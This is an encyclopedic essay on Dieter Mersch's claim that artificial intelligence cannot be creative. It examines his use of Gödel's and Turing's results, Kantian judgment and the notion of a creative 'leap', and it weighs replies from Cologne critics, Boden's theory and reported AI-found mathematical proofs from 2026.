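# Dieter Mersch's argument that artificial intelligence cannot be genuinely creative

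## Who Dieter Mersch is and what he claims about machines

Dieter Mersch is a German philosopher of media and art who argues that artificial intelligence cannot be creative. He concedes that computers can produce new pictures, poems and music, but he does not consider this creation. He thinks better technology won't change that, because the obstacle is the nature of algorithms. He draws on the mathematical logic of the 1930s as much as on the philosophy of art, which is unusual in this debate and fits his training. According to Diaphanes' author page, *Dieter Mersch*, he studied mathematics and philosophy in Cologne, Bochum and Darmstadt and became professor of media theory and media science at the University of Potsdam in 2004. In a 2020 contributor's note, *Dieter Mersch*, he says he completed his habilitation (the German qualification for a professorship) in 2000 and moved to the Zurich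 University of the Arts as professor of aesthetics in 2013.

Mersch developed this argument over about eight years. In *Digital Criticism* (2017), he called for a "critique of algorithmic reason", which nobody had yet written. He began that critique in two German articles in 2019. "Ideen zu einer Kritik algorithmischer Rationalität", in the Deutsche Zeitschrift für Philosophie, deals mainly with the mathematical foundations. The shorter *Kreativität und Künstliche Intelligenz*, in the Zeitschrift für Medienwissenschaft, applies the same reasoning to programs that compose or paint. A longer essay, *(Un)creative Artificial Intelligence*, followed around 2020 and also discusses particular artworks in detail. The book *Kann KI Kunst?* ("Can AI Do Art?", 2025) has about 385 pages before the bibliography, including a chapter that summarises the earlier critique.

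### The argument in outline

Mersch writes allusively, so readers have to assemble his argument, which runs roughly as follows. (1) Whatever a computer does, it does by executing algorithms, and this is true of neural networks as well as older programs. (2) An algorithm works within a framework of fixed symbols and rules, and no rule of that framework prescribes the step to a different framework. Mersch calls such a step a leap (*Sprung*). (3) Creativity depends on leaps. Producing something new is not enough, since chance can do that too. (4) A creative act also includes a judgment about which new thing is worth having. This takes reflexivity, meaning thought that considers its own act, method and medium, and applying rules repeatedly does not supply it. (5) Such judgment takes shape only within a society and its history, in which an algorithm has no part. Mersch concludes that a machine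 that executes algorithms cannot create, whatever it produces.

Mersch's claims about leaps and about judgment are separate arguments for the same conclusion, so either could be right even if the other is wrong. In the 2025 book, Mersch himself describes a double strategy, with one part mathematical and technical and the other aesthetic.

Mersch accepts in the 2019 essay that new things can arise by chance. He also grants that people find it hard to tell what computers make from original human work. An unprecedented machine-made melody therefore does not contradict him. In *(Un)creative Artificial Intelligence* he distinguishes novelty that deserves appreciation from "trivial novelty", which may be an accident or an anomaly, and he denies that an algorithm can adequately make this distinction.

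In the same essay, Mersch also writes that machines are "completely unable to think" and have neither consciousness nor a grasp of meaning, because all of these depend on social life. Just before this, he allows that machines might some day count as thinking, though only in "another kind" of way. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and his argument about creativity seems to need only the weaker one.

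### Algorithms, formal systems and Turing machines

An algorithm is a finite list of instructions so exact that a person can follow them without understanding their purpose. A child, for example, can do long multiplication correctly without knowing why it works.

A formal system consists of symbols, starting formulas (axioms) and mechanical rules for making new formulas from old ones. For example, a system might have a single stroke as its only axiom and one rule, which permits adding two strokes to any row already obtained. This produces rows of one, three, five strokes and so on. A clerk could check every derivation without knowing what an odd number is. A person looking at the system from outside notices that every row has an odd number of strokes, but no row expresses this.

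In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary device that models a person computing by rote. It has an endless tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. The symbol under the head and the machine's current internal state determine what the head writes, which way it moves, which state comes next and when the machine stops. Turing showed that one "universal" machine can simulate any other if the other's table is on its tape. A programmable computer is such a machine, except that its memory is limited. Logicians generally accept Church's thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can compute whatever a person can compute by following rules. The thesis has no proof, since "following rules" is an everyday notion, but Mersch considers it probable.

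Mersch goes back to a model as old as the Turing machine because it is so general. Neural networks, he writes in *(Un)creative Artificial Intelligence*, "are not fundamentally more powerful than Turing machines". He is right, at least about what can be computed, because training and running a network both consist of arithmetic that ordinary processors carry out. If Turing machines have a limit that bears on creativity, then a larger network has it too. Mersch therefore means his critique to cover every program, including those that work alongside an artist.

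Mersch uses "algorithmic rationality" to mean thinking that treats the world as material for such machines. His 2019 essay builds up the notion in stages. First, the world is divided into separate units, so that a photograph becomes a grid of coloured points and a melody becomes a series of pitches and durations. A code turns these units into data, computable rules transform the data, and a program puts the rules into a form that a universal Turing machine can run. Mersch observes that this procedure seems to have no limits only as long as one presupposes a world made up of signs, which somebody could write down completely, and leaves out whatever cannot be treated this way.

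Mersch objects to equating mathematics with computation and then treating computation as the measure of what is real. He does not object to mathematics itself, which, he points out, also includes the theory of spaces and relations, and problems that no algorithm solves. He also chose the word "rationality" deliberately. In 2017 he still spoke of algorithmic "reason", but he later preferred "rationality", which stresses that the operations are formal and instrumental.

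### A critique of validity, after Kant

Mersch uses "critique" in a technical sense taken from Immanuel Kant. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant examined what reason can know by its own means and where it oversteps them. He was interested more in the limits of reason itself than in the errors of individual philosophers. Mersch proposes the same kind of inquiry into computation, asking what this way of reasoning can and cannot achieve in principle. He calls this a critique of validity (*Geltungskritik*).

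Validity contrasts with genesis, the story of how something came about. Military money helped to build the first computers, which explains a good deal about their history but doesn't affect which problems a computer can solve. This is why *(Un)creative Artificial Intelligence* opens by setting aside analyses of digital surveillance, the theories of disciplinary and controlling societies that go back to Michel Foucault and Gilles Deleuze, and the economics of "data capitalism". Mersch adds that he does not consider them irrelevant.

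In the 2019 essay, Mersch aims these exclusions at his colleagues in cultural and media studies, many of whom followed the German media theorist Friedrich Kittler. Kittler held that one must understand digital systems through computer science, and he called those who could not read its languages illiterate. Mersch answers that scholars trained to analyze power never reach the question of validity, and that they should look at the underlying mathematics. Two years earlier, in *Digital Criticism*, he had complained that critics had spent too long on surveillance alone, and that projects such as WikiLeaks reproduce the technical structures they oppose. Yet that essay is largely about power, technology companies and the decay of public debate. There, the critique of algorithmic reason was meant to restrain the overproduction of truths and falsehoods on the internet, and the essay mentions creativity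 only in passing.

Mersch also does not keep to the exclusions later. Well into *(Un)creative Artificial Intelligence*, he calls artificial art "first and foremost industry" and traces its appeal to speed and mass production. These may be good observations about a market, but they don't support a claim about what algorithms cannot do in principle, so a reader testing that claim can leave them out.

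Mersch also takes part of his argument from Kant. On Kant's account, the senses deliver scattered impressions, and the imagination has to join them into a shape before concepts can apply. Mersch concludes that all orderly thought depends on a productive act, and he applies the same idea to computation. He argues that creativity makes proofs and calculations possible, but no calculation can capture it. The analogy is suggestive but proves little by itself, because the fact that thinking needs imagination does not show that imagination cannot be formally described. To show this, Mersch turns to mathematical logic, above all to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931.

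Mersch describes his critique as an a priori critique of formal foundations, not an empirical one of particular programs. An impressive poem from a machine would therefore not refute him directly, though it might lead someone to examine his premises more closely. The dull examples he spends many pages on don't support his argument either.

### Where he stands among earlier critics of machine thought

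The idea that brains resemble computers is as old as the computer. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts compared nerve cells, which either fire or do not, with the elements of logic, and the mathematician John von Neumann later said the nervous system appears digital at first inspection. Mersch finds the comparison too simple because it reduces the brain to the transmission of signals and neglects its plasticity. He then reviews earlier philosophers' criticisms of the computer model of the mind.

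In the early 1950s, Martin Heidegger distinguished thinking from calculating and provocatively claimed that science does not think. Hubert Dreyfus, following the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, argued that people think with their whole bodies. Robert Brandom pointed to the practical consequences of what we say and do, which remain open and depend on context. Anyone who acts meaningfully must separate the relevant consequences from the irrelevant ones, and formal inference alone does not do this.

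John Searle's Chinese Room is the best known of these arguments. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a closed room with a rulebook, receives Chinese characters through a slot and sends back the characters that the rules dictate. To readers outside, the answers look like those of a Chinese speaker, although the person inside understands none of them. Searle concluded that rules for handling symbols (syntax) are not enough to produce meaning (semantics). The standard answer is the "systems reply", which Searle discussed in his original 1980 article. According to this reply, the person is only one component, and any understanding belongs to the whole system of person, rulebook and notes. Searle countered that the person could memorise the rulebook and still understand nothing. Defenders of the reply were not persuaded, and the dispute remains unsettled. Mersch reports Searle's conclusion in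 the 2019 essay but does not discuss the systems reply.

Mersch takes the brain in a vat from Hilary Putnam. In this thought experiment, a brain has always lived in a vat, where a computer feeds it the experiences of an ordinary life. Putnam argued that the brain's words could not refer to real trees or vats, since it has never had any contact with them, and so it could not even truly think that it is a brain in a vat. Mersch reads this as showing that an isolated brain has no consistent standard for truth, reality or meaning, and says the same evidently goes for computer programs. Putnam used the example to argue against scepticism about our own situation. Mersch added the step to programs, which works only for a program as cut off from the world as the brain is.

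Mersch accepts the gap that all these authors see between following rules and grasping meaning, but he complains that they stop there. He says their objections are correct but do not reach the premises of the programs as a whole, which lie in the foundations of mathematics. Going further is attractive because someone who rejects Searle's view of meaning can dismiss the Chinese Room but still has to accept a theorem. However, a theorem holds only within its own terms, and someone still has to show that those terms are relevant to creativity.

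### The reply from Cologne

The most detailed reply to Mersch appears to be *Kommentar* (October 2020), a fourteen-page commentary on *(Un)creative Artificial Intelligence* by Georg Trogemann, Christian Heck and Mattis Kuhn of the Academy of Media Arts Cologne. They agree with Mersch that the AI of the time was not creative, did not think in the usual sense and had no consciousness, and they do not defend the industry's claims. They also lean towards rejecting functionalism, the view that a mind is whatever plays the right functional role, regardless of what it is made of. But they find him too quick to set limits on algorithms in general, and write that those limits are unfortunately not so easy to determine.

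Trogemann and colleagues mainly object that Mersch's idea of both algorithms and art is too narrow. He relies on the early theory of computability, in which a machine is closed off from any environment, while today's algorithms run inside an environment and interact with it. Trogemann and colleagues say that artificial brains in tanks are not the issue, and that one arrives at that picture only by starting from a closed mathematical theory. This is a good objection to Mersch's use of Putnam's brain in a vat, because a program that takes in camera images or answers from users is not isolated as the brain is. The objection does not show that the program understands anything, and they do not say that it does.

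They also point out that Mersch is wrong to write of neural networks with "thousands upon thousands of layers", since GPT-3, the largest language model they discuss, had 96. The error doesn't affect his argument, because the number of layers doesn't change what a Turing machine can compute. They would also rather ask what artists want to achieve with these systems than ask, as Mersch does, whether the machines are creative.

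## Gödel, Turing and the limits of algorithms in mathematics

Mersch takes the mathematical half of his argument from results that Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing published between 1931 and 1939. Both were responding to the German mathematician David Hilbert, who wanted to secure the foundations of mathematics with a formal system in which every properly stated proposition can be proved or disproved. Hilbert also wanted a proof, by simple finite means, that the system contains no contradiction, and a procedure that decides whether any given proposition follows from the axioms. Between them, Gödel, Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church showed that none of these goals can be achieved. Mersch sees these results as revealing a limit within mathematics, and he places creativity beyond that limit.

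### Incompleteness, halting and counting

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem applies to any formal system that is consistent (it never proves both a statement and its negation), contains a modest amount of arithmetic, and has axioms that a mechanical procedure can list. Every such system has a statement that it can neither prove nor disprove. Gödel showed this by assigning numbers to formulas and proofs, which turns claims about provability into claims about numbers. He could then construct a sentence that is true exactly when the system contains no proof of it. If the system proved the sentence, it would contradict itself, so a consistent system does not prove it, and the sentence is therefore true. J. Barkley Rosser later modified the sentence so that consistency alone also rules out a disproof. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind that contains the usual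 axioms of arithmetic cannot prove the statement expressing its own consistency.

Mersch's summary of Gödel's theorem in the 2019 essay mentions arithmetic but omits the requirement that the system be consistent. The logician Philip Welch states this condition explicitly in *Some Reflections on Alan Turing's Centenary* (2012). It is necessary because an inconsistent system proves every statement and so leaves none undecided. The omission matters because the main objection to the best-known philosophical use of Gödel depends on the consistency condition.

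Turing's 1936 result concerns programs. Suppose a program H could determine, for every program and every input, whether the program would eventually stop. One could then write a program D that takes the text of a program and uses H to determine whether that program stops when given its own text. If H outputs "stops", D runs forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore stops exactly if it does not stop. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist. Turing's own version was about machines that keep printing digits, and the name "halting problem" came later.

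Mersch calls Gödel's theorems and the halting problem equivalent, which slightly overstates their close connection. If a formal system proved only truths and settled every question about whether a program stops, a program could solve the halting problem by listing the system's proofs until it found the answer. Since no program can solve the halting problem, no such system exists.

Mersch then compares the number of Turing machines with the number of functions. A finite table describes each Turing machine, so one can put all the machines in a numbered list. No such list can contain every function that assigns a whole number to each whole number. Given any list of these functions, one can define a new function whose value at 1 is one more than the first function's value at 1, whose value at 2 is one more than the second function's value at 2, and so on. The new function differs from every function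 on the list. There are therefore far more functions than machines, so most functions are uncomputable.

Mersch infers that no algorithm can decide in general what is computable. This is true, but it follows from arguments like the one about H, not from the counting argument alone. The counting argument also does not distinguish people from machines. Anything a person could write down is a finite text, and one can list the finite texts too, so people cannot describe most of these functions either.

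### Turing's sequence of systems

The work that matters most to Mersch is Turing's doctoral dissertation, *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), which studies how far adding axioms can repair incompleteness. Let L be the usual axioms for the whole numbers. If L is consistent, it does not prove Con(L), the arithmetical statement that expresses L's consistency. Adding Con(L) to L gives a new system, L', but if L' is consistent, it does not prove Con(L'). Adding that statement gives L'', which has the same limitation, and so on. After all the finite steps, one can combine the axioms of every system so far into a larger system, add the statement that this one is consistent, and continue from there.

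In the 2019 essay, Mersch describes L as a demonstrably complete system that Turing extended to another complete system. This can't be right, because a complete system would need no extension. Mersch corrects the error in the later essay, where each system is more complete than the one before, as in Turing's own account.

Mersch's main inference is that no machine can make the transition from one system, L, to the next, L', which he says is why Turing had to speak of an "oracle". He argues that indefinitely many transitions are possible and that no general law leads from L to L', only an intuition or a creative invention. On this picture, mathematics consists of deterministic machines with a leap between each one and the next, and algorithms can carry out a goal but do not supply one. Since no rule governs the leap, Mersch thinks that people can only make it aesthetically, by what Kant called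 reflective judgment, which works without a given rule. He concludes in *(Un)creative Artificial Intelligence* that a "poetics of findings" makes mathematics "equal parts science and art".

### What is mechanical in the sequence and what is not

Turing's paper contradicts the central step of this argument. Turing stipulates that the method for getting from one system to its successor is "an effective procedure for obtaining the rules of procedure" of the new system, and by "effective" he means mechanical. A programmer can write a short routine that does this by reading the axioms of L, writing out Con(L) and appending it. Running the routine on its own output gives L'', then L''', and so on. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinal logics* (1998) defines an ordinal logic, Turing's name for such a construction, as a "uniform effective means" of assigning a system to each stage.

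Mersch could answer that writing down an axiom is easy but knowing that it is true is hard. Turing would partly agree, since he describes the added axioms as "seen intuitively to be correct". But anyone who accepts the axioms of L as true has good reason to accept Con(L), because valid reasoning from true axioms never produces a contradiction. Accepting Con(L) in this way requires trust in L, but it is hard to see what it requires anyone to invent.

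Turing does find a place for intuition that no machine can fill, but it comes after the finite stages. To continue beyond them he needs ordinals, which extend counting past all the finite numbers. A machine can build the system for such a stage only from a notation, a finite expression that lays out all the earlier stages in order. Some expressions look like notations but are faulty because the order they produce descends without end. Turing proved that no general method can tell the genuine notations from the faulty ones. A mathematician who uses the sequence must therefore recognise a notation as genuine by intuition, and can do the rest by calculation.

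Turing proved that for every true statement of the form "all whole numbers have property P", where a machine can check P for each number, some notation for a stage just after the finite ones leads to a system that proves the statement. As Welch explains, Turing constructs the notation from the statement itself, so that it is genuine if the statement is true and leads to an inconsistent system if the statement is false. To learn anything from the proof, one must already know that the notation is genuine, which is in general harder than the original question. Turing called this completeness theorem "of no value". He wrote that one could prove Fermat's last theorem with it, but only by assuming the theorem in the choice of notation.

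Turing introduces the oracle for a different purpose, in a short section about whether there are problems beyond the "number-theoretic" ones, a class he had defined earlier that includes Fermat's last theorem and the Riemann hypothesis. He imagines an unspecified means of solving every problem in that class and adds it to an ordinary machine as one extra operation. He then shows, by an argument like the one about D, that these stronger machines still cannot solve a certain problem about themselves, so that problem lies outside the class. Welch notes that Turing does not use the oracle again in the paper, and it plays no part in the step from L to L'.

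The oracle would also be a poor model of human intuition. The essay *Alan Turing* points out that it is too powerful to be a mental faculty, since no human being could determine at once whether any given machine is of the required kind. The essay also mentions a second oracle, later in Turing's paper, that recognises ordinal notations. This one is closer to what Mersch wants, but it is used to choose notations, not to move from one system to the next.

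Mersch also quotes Turing's remark that mathematical reasoning combines intuition and ingenuity. Turing's intuition consists of spontaneous judgments that something is correct, which are often but not always right. Ingenuity is the skill of finding a good arrangement of steps, which most people would call a mathematician's inventiveness. Turing thinks a machine can in principle do without ingenuity, because a program can list every proof in a formal system until the desired theorem appears. In this way "ingenuity is replaced by patience". Mersch is right that Turing thought no formal system could make intuition superfluous. But Mersch's argument needs an irreplaceable ability to invent, and Turing's intuition is an ability to recognise truths.

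A footnote to the same passage would have supported Mersch's argument better. In it, Turing says he is leaving out "that most important faculty which distinguishes topics of interest from others". This is close to the point about the fairy who does not tell us what to wish for, but Turing proves nothing about the faculty.

### Gödel's disjunction and the strength of Mersch's claim

Mersch is correct that no machine can generate all the true statements of mathematics. Gödel left open whether people can do better. Suppose some machine produced exactly the mathematical statements that people could ever prove. By Gödel's theorem, there would be a true statement that the machine does not produce, so people could never prove it either. Therefore, either no machine captures human mathematical thought, or there are problems that neither people nor machines will ever solve. Philosophers call this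 Gödel's disjunction, and both halves may be true.

John Lucas tried to establish the first half in 1961, and Roger Penrose later developed the argument in two books. Lucas argued that, given any machine that supposedly models my mind, I can construct its Gödel sentence and see that it is true, while the machine cannot prove it, so I am not that machine. The main reply, which Hilary Putnam had made in 1960, is that the sentence is true only if the machine is consistent, a condition that Mersch's summary omits. I can show that *if* the machine is consistent, then its Gödel sentence is true, but the machine can prove this conditional too. To conclude that the sentence is true, I would have to know that the machine is consistent, and nobody has shown that a person could know this about a system as complicated as a human mind.

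In the 2019 essay, Mersch calls the arguments of Lucas and Penrose disputed and says they are indications, not proofs. He concedes that one can deduce neither a definite boundary for artificial intelligence nor the absence of one. He considers the hypothesis that brains and formal machines are alike highly improbable (*hochgradig unwahrscheinlich*), because meaning, embodiment and the social character of knowledge do not seem to be reconstructible within it. None of these reasons comes from mathematical logic. His other German article of that year, a longer one on mathematical foundations, is similarly cautious. There he thinks that Gödel and Turing yield no unambiguous result and lead at best to the disjunction, so he turns to creativity and the difficulty of evaluating non-trivial results.

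Mersch drops this caution by about 2020. *(Un)creative Artificial Intelligence* states that "it can nevertheless be demonstrated" that creativity cannot itself be put into algorithmic form, and that all algorithms face a fundamental limit. The mathematical part of the essay moves from Gödel's theorem to Turing's sequence without discussing the disjunction. In the 2019 essay, Mersch had already followed the concession with the leap between systems, insisting that no machine can make it. But if the leap is meant to supply the missing demonstration, it fails, because the step from L to L' is mechanical. The theorems had not changed between the two essays, and they support the earlier verdict.

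### Single programs and finite works

Trogemann and colleagues in Cologne object to using these theorems at all. They point out that proofs like Turing's have the form "there can be no algorithm that, for all of infinitely many cases…", which is compatible with a program that gets a great many cases right. For example, both a competent programmer and a piece of software can tell that a loop that counts to ten will stop. They doubt that results about completeness, consistency and provability reveal much about what a particular program can do if it learns and interacts with its surroundings. They add that neither thinking nor computing is mainly about truth, completeness and consistency.

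This seems right, except that learning by itself does not exempt a program from Gödel's theorems, since a program together with its learning rule is still a program. Interaction makes more of a difference, because a program that takes in new data or axioms from people is no longer the closed system to which the theorems apply. How much it can prove then depends partly on what people give it.

The theorems are even less relevant to finished works. For any finite text, digital picture or recording, there is a program that stores it and outputs it. There are also only finitely many pictures of a thousand by a thousand points in a fixed number of colours, so a simple program could produce them all in turn. Uncomputability arises only where there are infinitely many questions to answer, so it cannot stop a machine from producing a particular poem or painting. Mersch could accept this, because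 his claim concerns how a work comes about and who judges it, but he would then have to defend the claim on those grounds rather than by appealing to Gödel.

### The AI proofs of 2026

Mersch also makes a more testable claim about mathematical practice. In the later essay, he writes that mathematical solutions need "non-mathematical invention or creativity" to find new paths outside formalised schemes. If no algorithm can supply this, we should not expect programs to come up with fundamentally new constructions. In 2020 the question had little practical importance, and Trogemann and colleagues thought the way software was changing mathematicians' work mattered more than whether computers could do mathematics alone.

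In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that an AI had found, along with a version for the proof-checking program Lean. Subhash Khot's conjecture concerns puzzles with many constraints, each linking two unknowns so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. According to the conjecture, it is extremely hard in general (NP-hard) to distinguish puzzles in which nearly all the constraints can hold at once from those in which hardly any can.

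The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), reported Dana Moshkovitz's opinion that the proof invents a completely new construction. Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009 (Aaronson, *Podcast about the Topic*, 2026). Earlier attempts had relied on two known codes, the Long Code and the Hadamard Code, which rewrite information with so much redundancy that reading a few symbols can reveal an error. Aaronson's *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (November 2026) summarises a three-hour talk in which Moshkovitz explained where those attempts got stuck and how a new tree-based code, discovered by the AI, avoids the problem.

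In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong author djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, against a quarter of the human results of the past decade. This suggests that the programs are not mainly good at hunting for counterexamples, which would look more like Turing's patience than like invention. In another case, which Quanta Magazine reported, an AI discovered an object that an influential 1996 paper had declared impossible.

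These results are consistent with Gödel's and Turing's theorems. Given enough time, a program can find any proof that exists in a formal system, and the theorems don't rule out a machine that finds proofs quickly. But these results do count against Mersch's view that new paths in mathematics require something no algorithm has.

Mersch could reply that a leap, strictly speaking, leads to a new formal system, whereas the new proof stays within Lean's axioms. But mathematicians derive nearly all their theorems from one standard set of axioms, so by this measure almost no human mathematics is creative either. If a leap is instead a new idea that existing methods did not prescribe, the tree-based code is a good candidate for one.

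A better defence is that people chose the problems and decided that they mattered. Mersch does not offer this as a reply to these proofs, but it fits his fairy and Turing's footnote. Khot posed the conjecture, and human experts had made it famous. After an earlier batch of OpenAI results, the computer scientist Henry Yuen (2026) wrote of the problems in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*: "I feel their importance in my bones". A defender could add that Moshkovitz, Khot and several colleagues spent weeks working through the AI's proof, and that a proof becomes part of mathematics only when somebody understands it.

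The division of labour is already less clear than this suggests. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026) reports that algorithms in some cases formulate a conjecture, prove it and verify the proof with minimal human intervention. Part of the defence still holds, because this does not show that algorithms can tell an important conjecture from a dull one.

However, this point proves less than Mersch needs. Moshkovitz spent years on a problem that Khot had posed, and nobody would call her work uncreative for that reason. It is therefore not obvious why working on somebody else's question should disqualify a program from being creative. Mersch would have to argue that Moshkovitz, unlike the program, could judge for herself why the question was worth pursuing.

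## Why Mersch says that producing something new is not enough

Mersch's second argument is about judgment and does not depend on mathematical logic. Since chance can also produce new things, a creator must be able to tell a creation from a mere oddity. Mersch thinks that making this distinction requires reflexivity and a place in a society and its history, and that algorithms have neither.

Mersch did not always grant that machines can produce new things. Reinisch (2020), in *Wenn es ein Algorithmus kann, ist es nicht mehr kreativ*, quotes a 2005 essay in which Mersch says that digital technologies provide control and self-regulation but not the invention of anything new. His later position, which grants that machines can produce new things, is easier to defend, but it carries a risk illustrated by Reinisch's title, a phrase from the science writer Manuela Lenzen meaning that if an algorithm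 can do something, it is no longer creative. Using the word this way makes it true by definition that machines cannot be creative. Mersch therefore has to explain what creativity requires without just excluding whatever machines can do.

### Novelty, alterity and the leap

Mersch uses "novelty" to mean only that something did not exist before, which is easy to achieve. A program that picks forty notes at random from the twelve semitones of an octave will almost always produce a new melody, because the number of possible melodies has 44 digits.

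Mersch contrasts novelty with alterity, a radical otherness that cannot be traced back to what is already known. He takes the idea partly from the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who wrote that no concept captures the encounter with another person. In music, for example, a newly composed waltz in C major is novel, but listeners already have all the concepts they need for it. When Arnold Schoenberg stopped writing in keys around 1908, anyone who applied the usual rules of harmony had to call the result a mistake. Listeners needed a different idea of what music could be to hear it as music.

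A step of this kind is a leap in Mersch's sense, which he distinguishes from a random jump. The program that picks notes by chance also leaves the key, usually within a bar or two, but that leads to nothing. In the 2019 essay, Mersch writes that artificial creativity stages only senseless jumps. He says a leap is never aimless, because it remains connected with a whole that includes the cultural and existential conditions of human life. Schoenberg, for instance, thought composers had already stretched harmony so far that keys no longer held it together.

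In *(Un)creative Artificial Intelligence*, however, Mersch says that a leap can land only if it "knows nothing of how and where" the transition will occur. This seems to contradict the claim that leaps are not aimless. Perhaps he means that no rule fixes the direction in advance, although people can explain afterwards why the step mattered. That reading fits his view that judgment always comes after the event.

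### Judgment without a rule

Kant distinguished determining judgment, in which one applies a rule or concept one already has to a case, from reflective judgment, in which one has only the case and must look for a concept that fits it. In 1926 American customs officers taxed Constantin Brancusi's *Bird in Space*, a tall piece of polished bronze, as a metal utensil. Sculptures were exempt from duty, but the officers applied the rule that a sculpture should imitate something in nature, and this one did not look like a bird. When Brancusi went to court, the judges had to ask whether that rule still suited what sculptors were doing, which comes closer to reflective judgment. They heard testimony from artists and critics and ruled for Brancusi in 1928.

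The case also shows why Mersch ties judgment to society and history. He thinks that a judgment becomes plausible when people defend it, and that people know what was valuable only after seeing what lost its novelty. The judges in 1928 could not have decided as they did if the public had not been arguing about modern art for years.

Mersch is less clear about whose judgment counts. At times he writes as if makers must be able to judge their own work, but elsewhere he says people can recognise an object as creative only once it has gained acceptance. If acceptance is enough, a machine's picture could gain it too, so his conclusion depends on the maker's judgment. But makers are often poor judges. Franz Kafka, for example, asked his friend Max Brod to burn his unpublished manuscripts. Bozenhard recounts in *Criss-Crossing Creativity* that Plato thought poets compose under divine possession and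 do not know what they are talking about. Such a poet would have the inspiration Mersch values but lack the reflexivity he demands.

Mersch gives one direct argument that no program could contain this kind of judgment. He says the ability to judge comes before any mathematical model and makes the model possible, so it cannot be part of the model. People did have to judge pictures before anyone could write a program to rate them, just as children get much of their taste from people who had taste before them. But this is a point about origins, and Mersch himself insists on separating the origin of a way of reasoning from what it can achieve.

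A better version of the argument may be that any program that rates pictures uses some standard, and one can always ask whether that standard is a good one. A second program could assess the standard, but it would need a standard of its own, and so on. However, people face the same regress, and they too stop somewhere, usually at something that simply seems right to them.

### Recursion and reflexivity

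Recursion means applying a procedure repeatedly to its own results. For example, a program might copy a four-note phrase one step higher, then copy that copy one step higher, and so on. Reflexive thinking, by contrast, keeps moving between its object, the act of thinking, and its method and medium. A composer using the same device might notice halfway through that it has become a cliché and wonder why a piece of music should build to a climax at all.

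Trogemann and colleagues reply that algorithms do refer to and steer themselves. A program chooses its next step based on its earlier results. Computers spend much of their time on calculations about themselves, and some programming languages provide reflective operations. They agree that this is not human reflection, but they see nothing wrong with calling it reflection.

One of their examples is slightly wrong. They say that self-reference distinguishes the powerful "µ-recursion" from the weaker "primitive recursion", but the difference is that µ-recursion can search for a number without a limit set in advance. A theorem by the American logician Stephen Kleene would have been a better example. It implies that for any computation that can be performed on a program's text, there is a program that performs it on its own text.

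Self-reference therefore cannot be what separates people from programs. The composer in the example does something more specific by comparing a method with its purpose and dropping the method. Language models can also produce criticism of their own drafts and propose a different approach. Mersch would presumably say that this is still recursion, because the model has no sense of what the criticism is about. He may be right, but then the disagreement is about understanding, as it was with Searle's Chinese Room, and the distinction between recursion and reflexivity does not resolve it.

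### Black Square and negativity

Mersch thinks that art is always art about art, meaning that every work also changes art itself. His example is Kazimir Malevich's *Black Square* of 1915, a black shape on a white ground. It depicts nothing but is still a picture. Mersch sees it as an attempt to end one era of art and begin another. He uses "negativity" for the moment in a creative act that rejects or exceeds existing concepts. Malevich rejected the assumption that a picture has to show something, and this rejection does not follow from the idea of a picture that he inherited.

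Malevich's square is a good example because its importance comes from its relation to the paintings that he and his viewers knew, not from the novelty of the image. The English physician Robert Fludd had printed a black square as early as 1617, to represent the darkness before creation, and a programmer can now draw one with a line or two of code. It is less clear what the example proves about machines. Mersch writes that a machine's "principle of production does not allow for negativity", but he gives no reason beyond his earlier claim that programs only follow rules and extend statistical patterns.

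Krewani (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) und Kunst*, objects that Mersch's idea of art is normative and leaves out conceptual art, such as the urinal that Marcel Duchamp presented as art. This seems partly unfair, since a urinal in an exhibition is a clear case of art about art. But Krewani is right that the urinal could become art even though it was industrially produced. By the same reasoning, someone could turn a computer-generated image into a work of art by choosing it. Mersch could accept this and credit the person who chose the image.

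### Boden's theory and the charge of circularity

The British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden offers an account of creativity that leaves room for machines. In *The Creative Mind* (1990) and later work, she describes a creative idea as one that is new, surprising and valuable, and she distinguishes three ways of reaching it:

- Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as many poetic images do.
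- Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within an accepted style or theory, such as another fugue.
- Transformational creativity changes a rule that defines the style or theory, so that previously impossible ideas become possible. Boden's examples include Schoenberg's abandonment of keys and August Kekulé's proposal that the benzene molecule is a ring, when chemists were used to thinking of chains.

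Mersch calls this circular, because Boden explains novelty with words like "new", "different" and "for the first time". This objection is mostly mistaken, because Boden wants to define creativity, and one can find out whether something is new without knowing whether it is creative. For the most radical cases, she also has a test that avoids these words. She asks whether the earlier rules could have generated the idea, which is close to Mersch's own notion of a leap. Mersch is also wrong to say that all her examples come from the natural sciences, because one of them is the composer Schoenberg.

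Mersch has a stronger point about value. Boden says that a creative idea must be useful, illuminating or challenging in some way, and Mersch complains that it remains unclear what is "of value". But his own criterion is no clearer. He says that the novelty that matters shares in the fundamental truths of an epoch, and people disagree about those at least as much as about value.

Transformational creativity seems to answer the claim that machines stay within given parameters, because programs can change the rules they use. In 1991 the American computer artist Karl Sims presented a program that makes pictures from formulas and alters the formulas at random, for instance by nesting one inside another. The later pictures come from formulas that nobody wrote. A defender of Mersch can reply that the rules for altering formulas stay the same. The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins made a related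 point in 2006, when he described transformation as a higher-level exploration of sets of rules.

This reply is correct but does not distinguish machines from people. Every program has some lowest level of fixed rules, and nobody has shown that human brains lack one. Programs can leave the "given parameters" if these are the rules of a style, but if they are the rules at the lowest level, we do not know that people can leave theirs either. Relying so heavily on rules may also be a mistake. Bozenhard observes that writers on creativity tend to explain spectacular cases as rule-breaking but disagree about what it means to break or follow a rule. His alternative draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein and starts from human practices.

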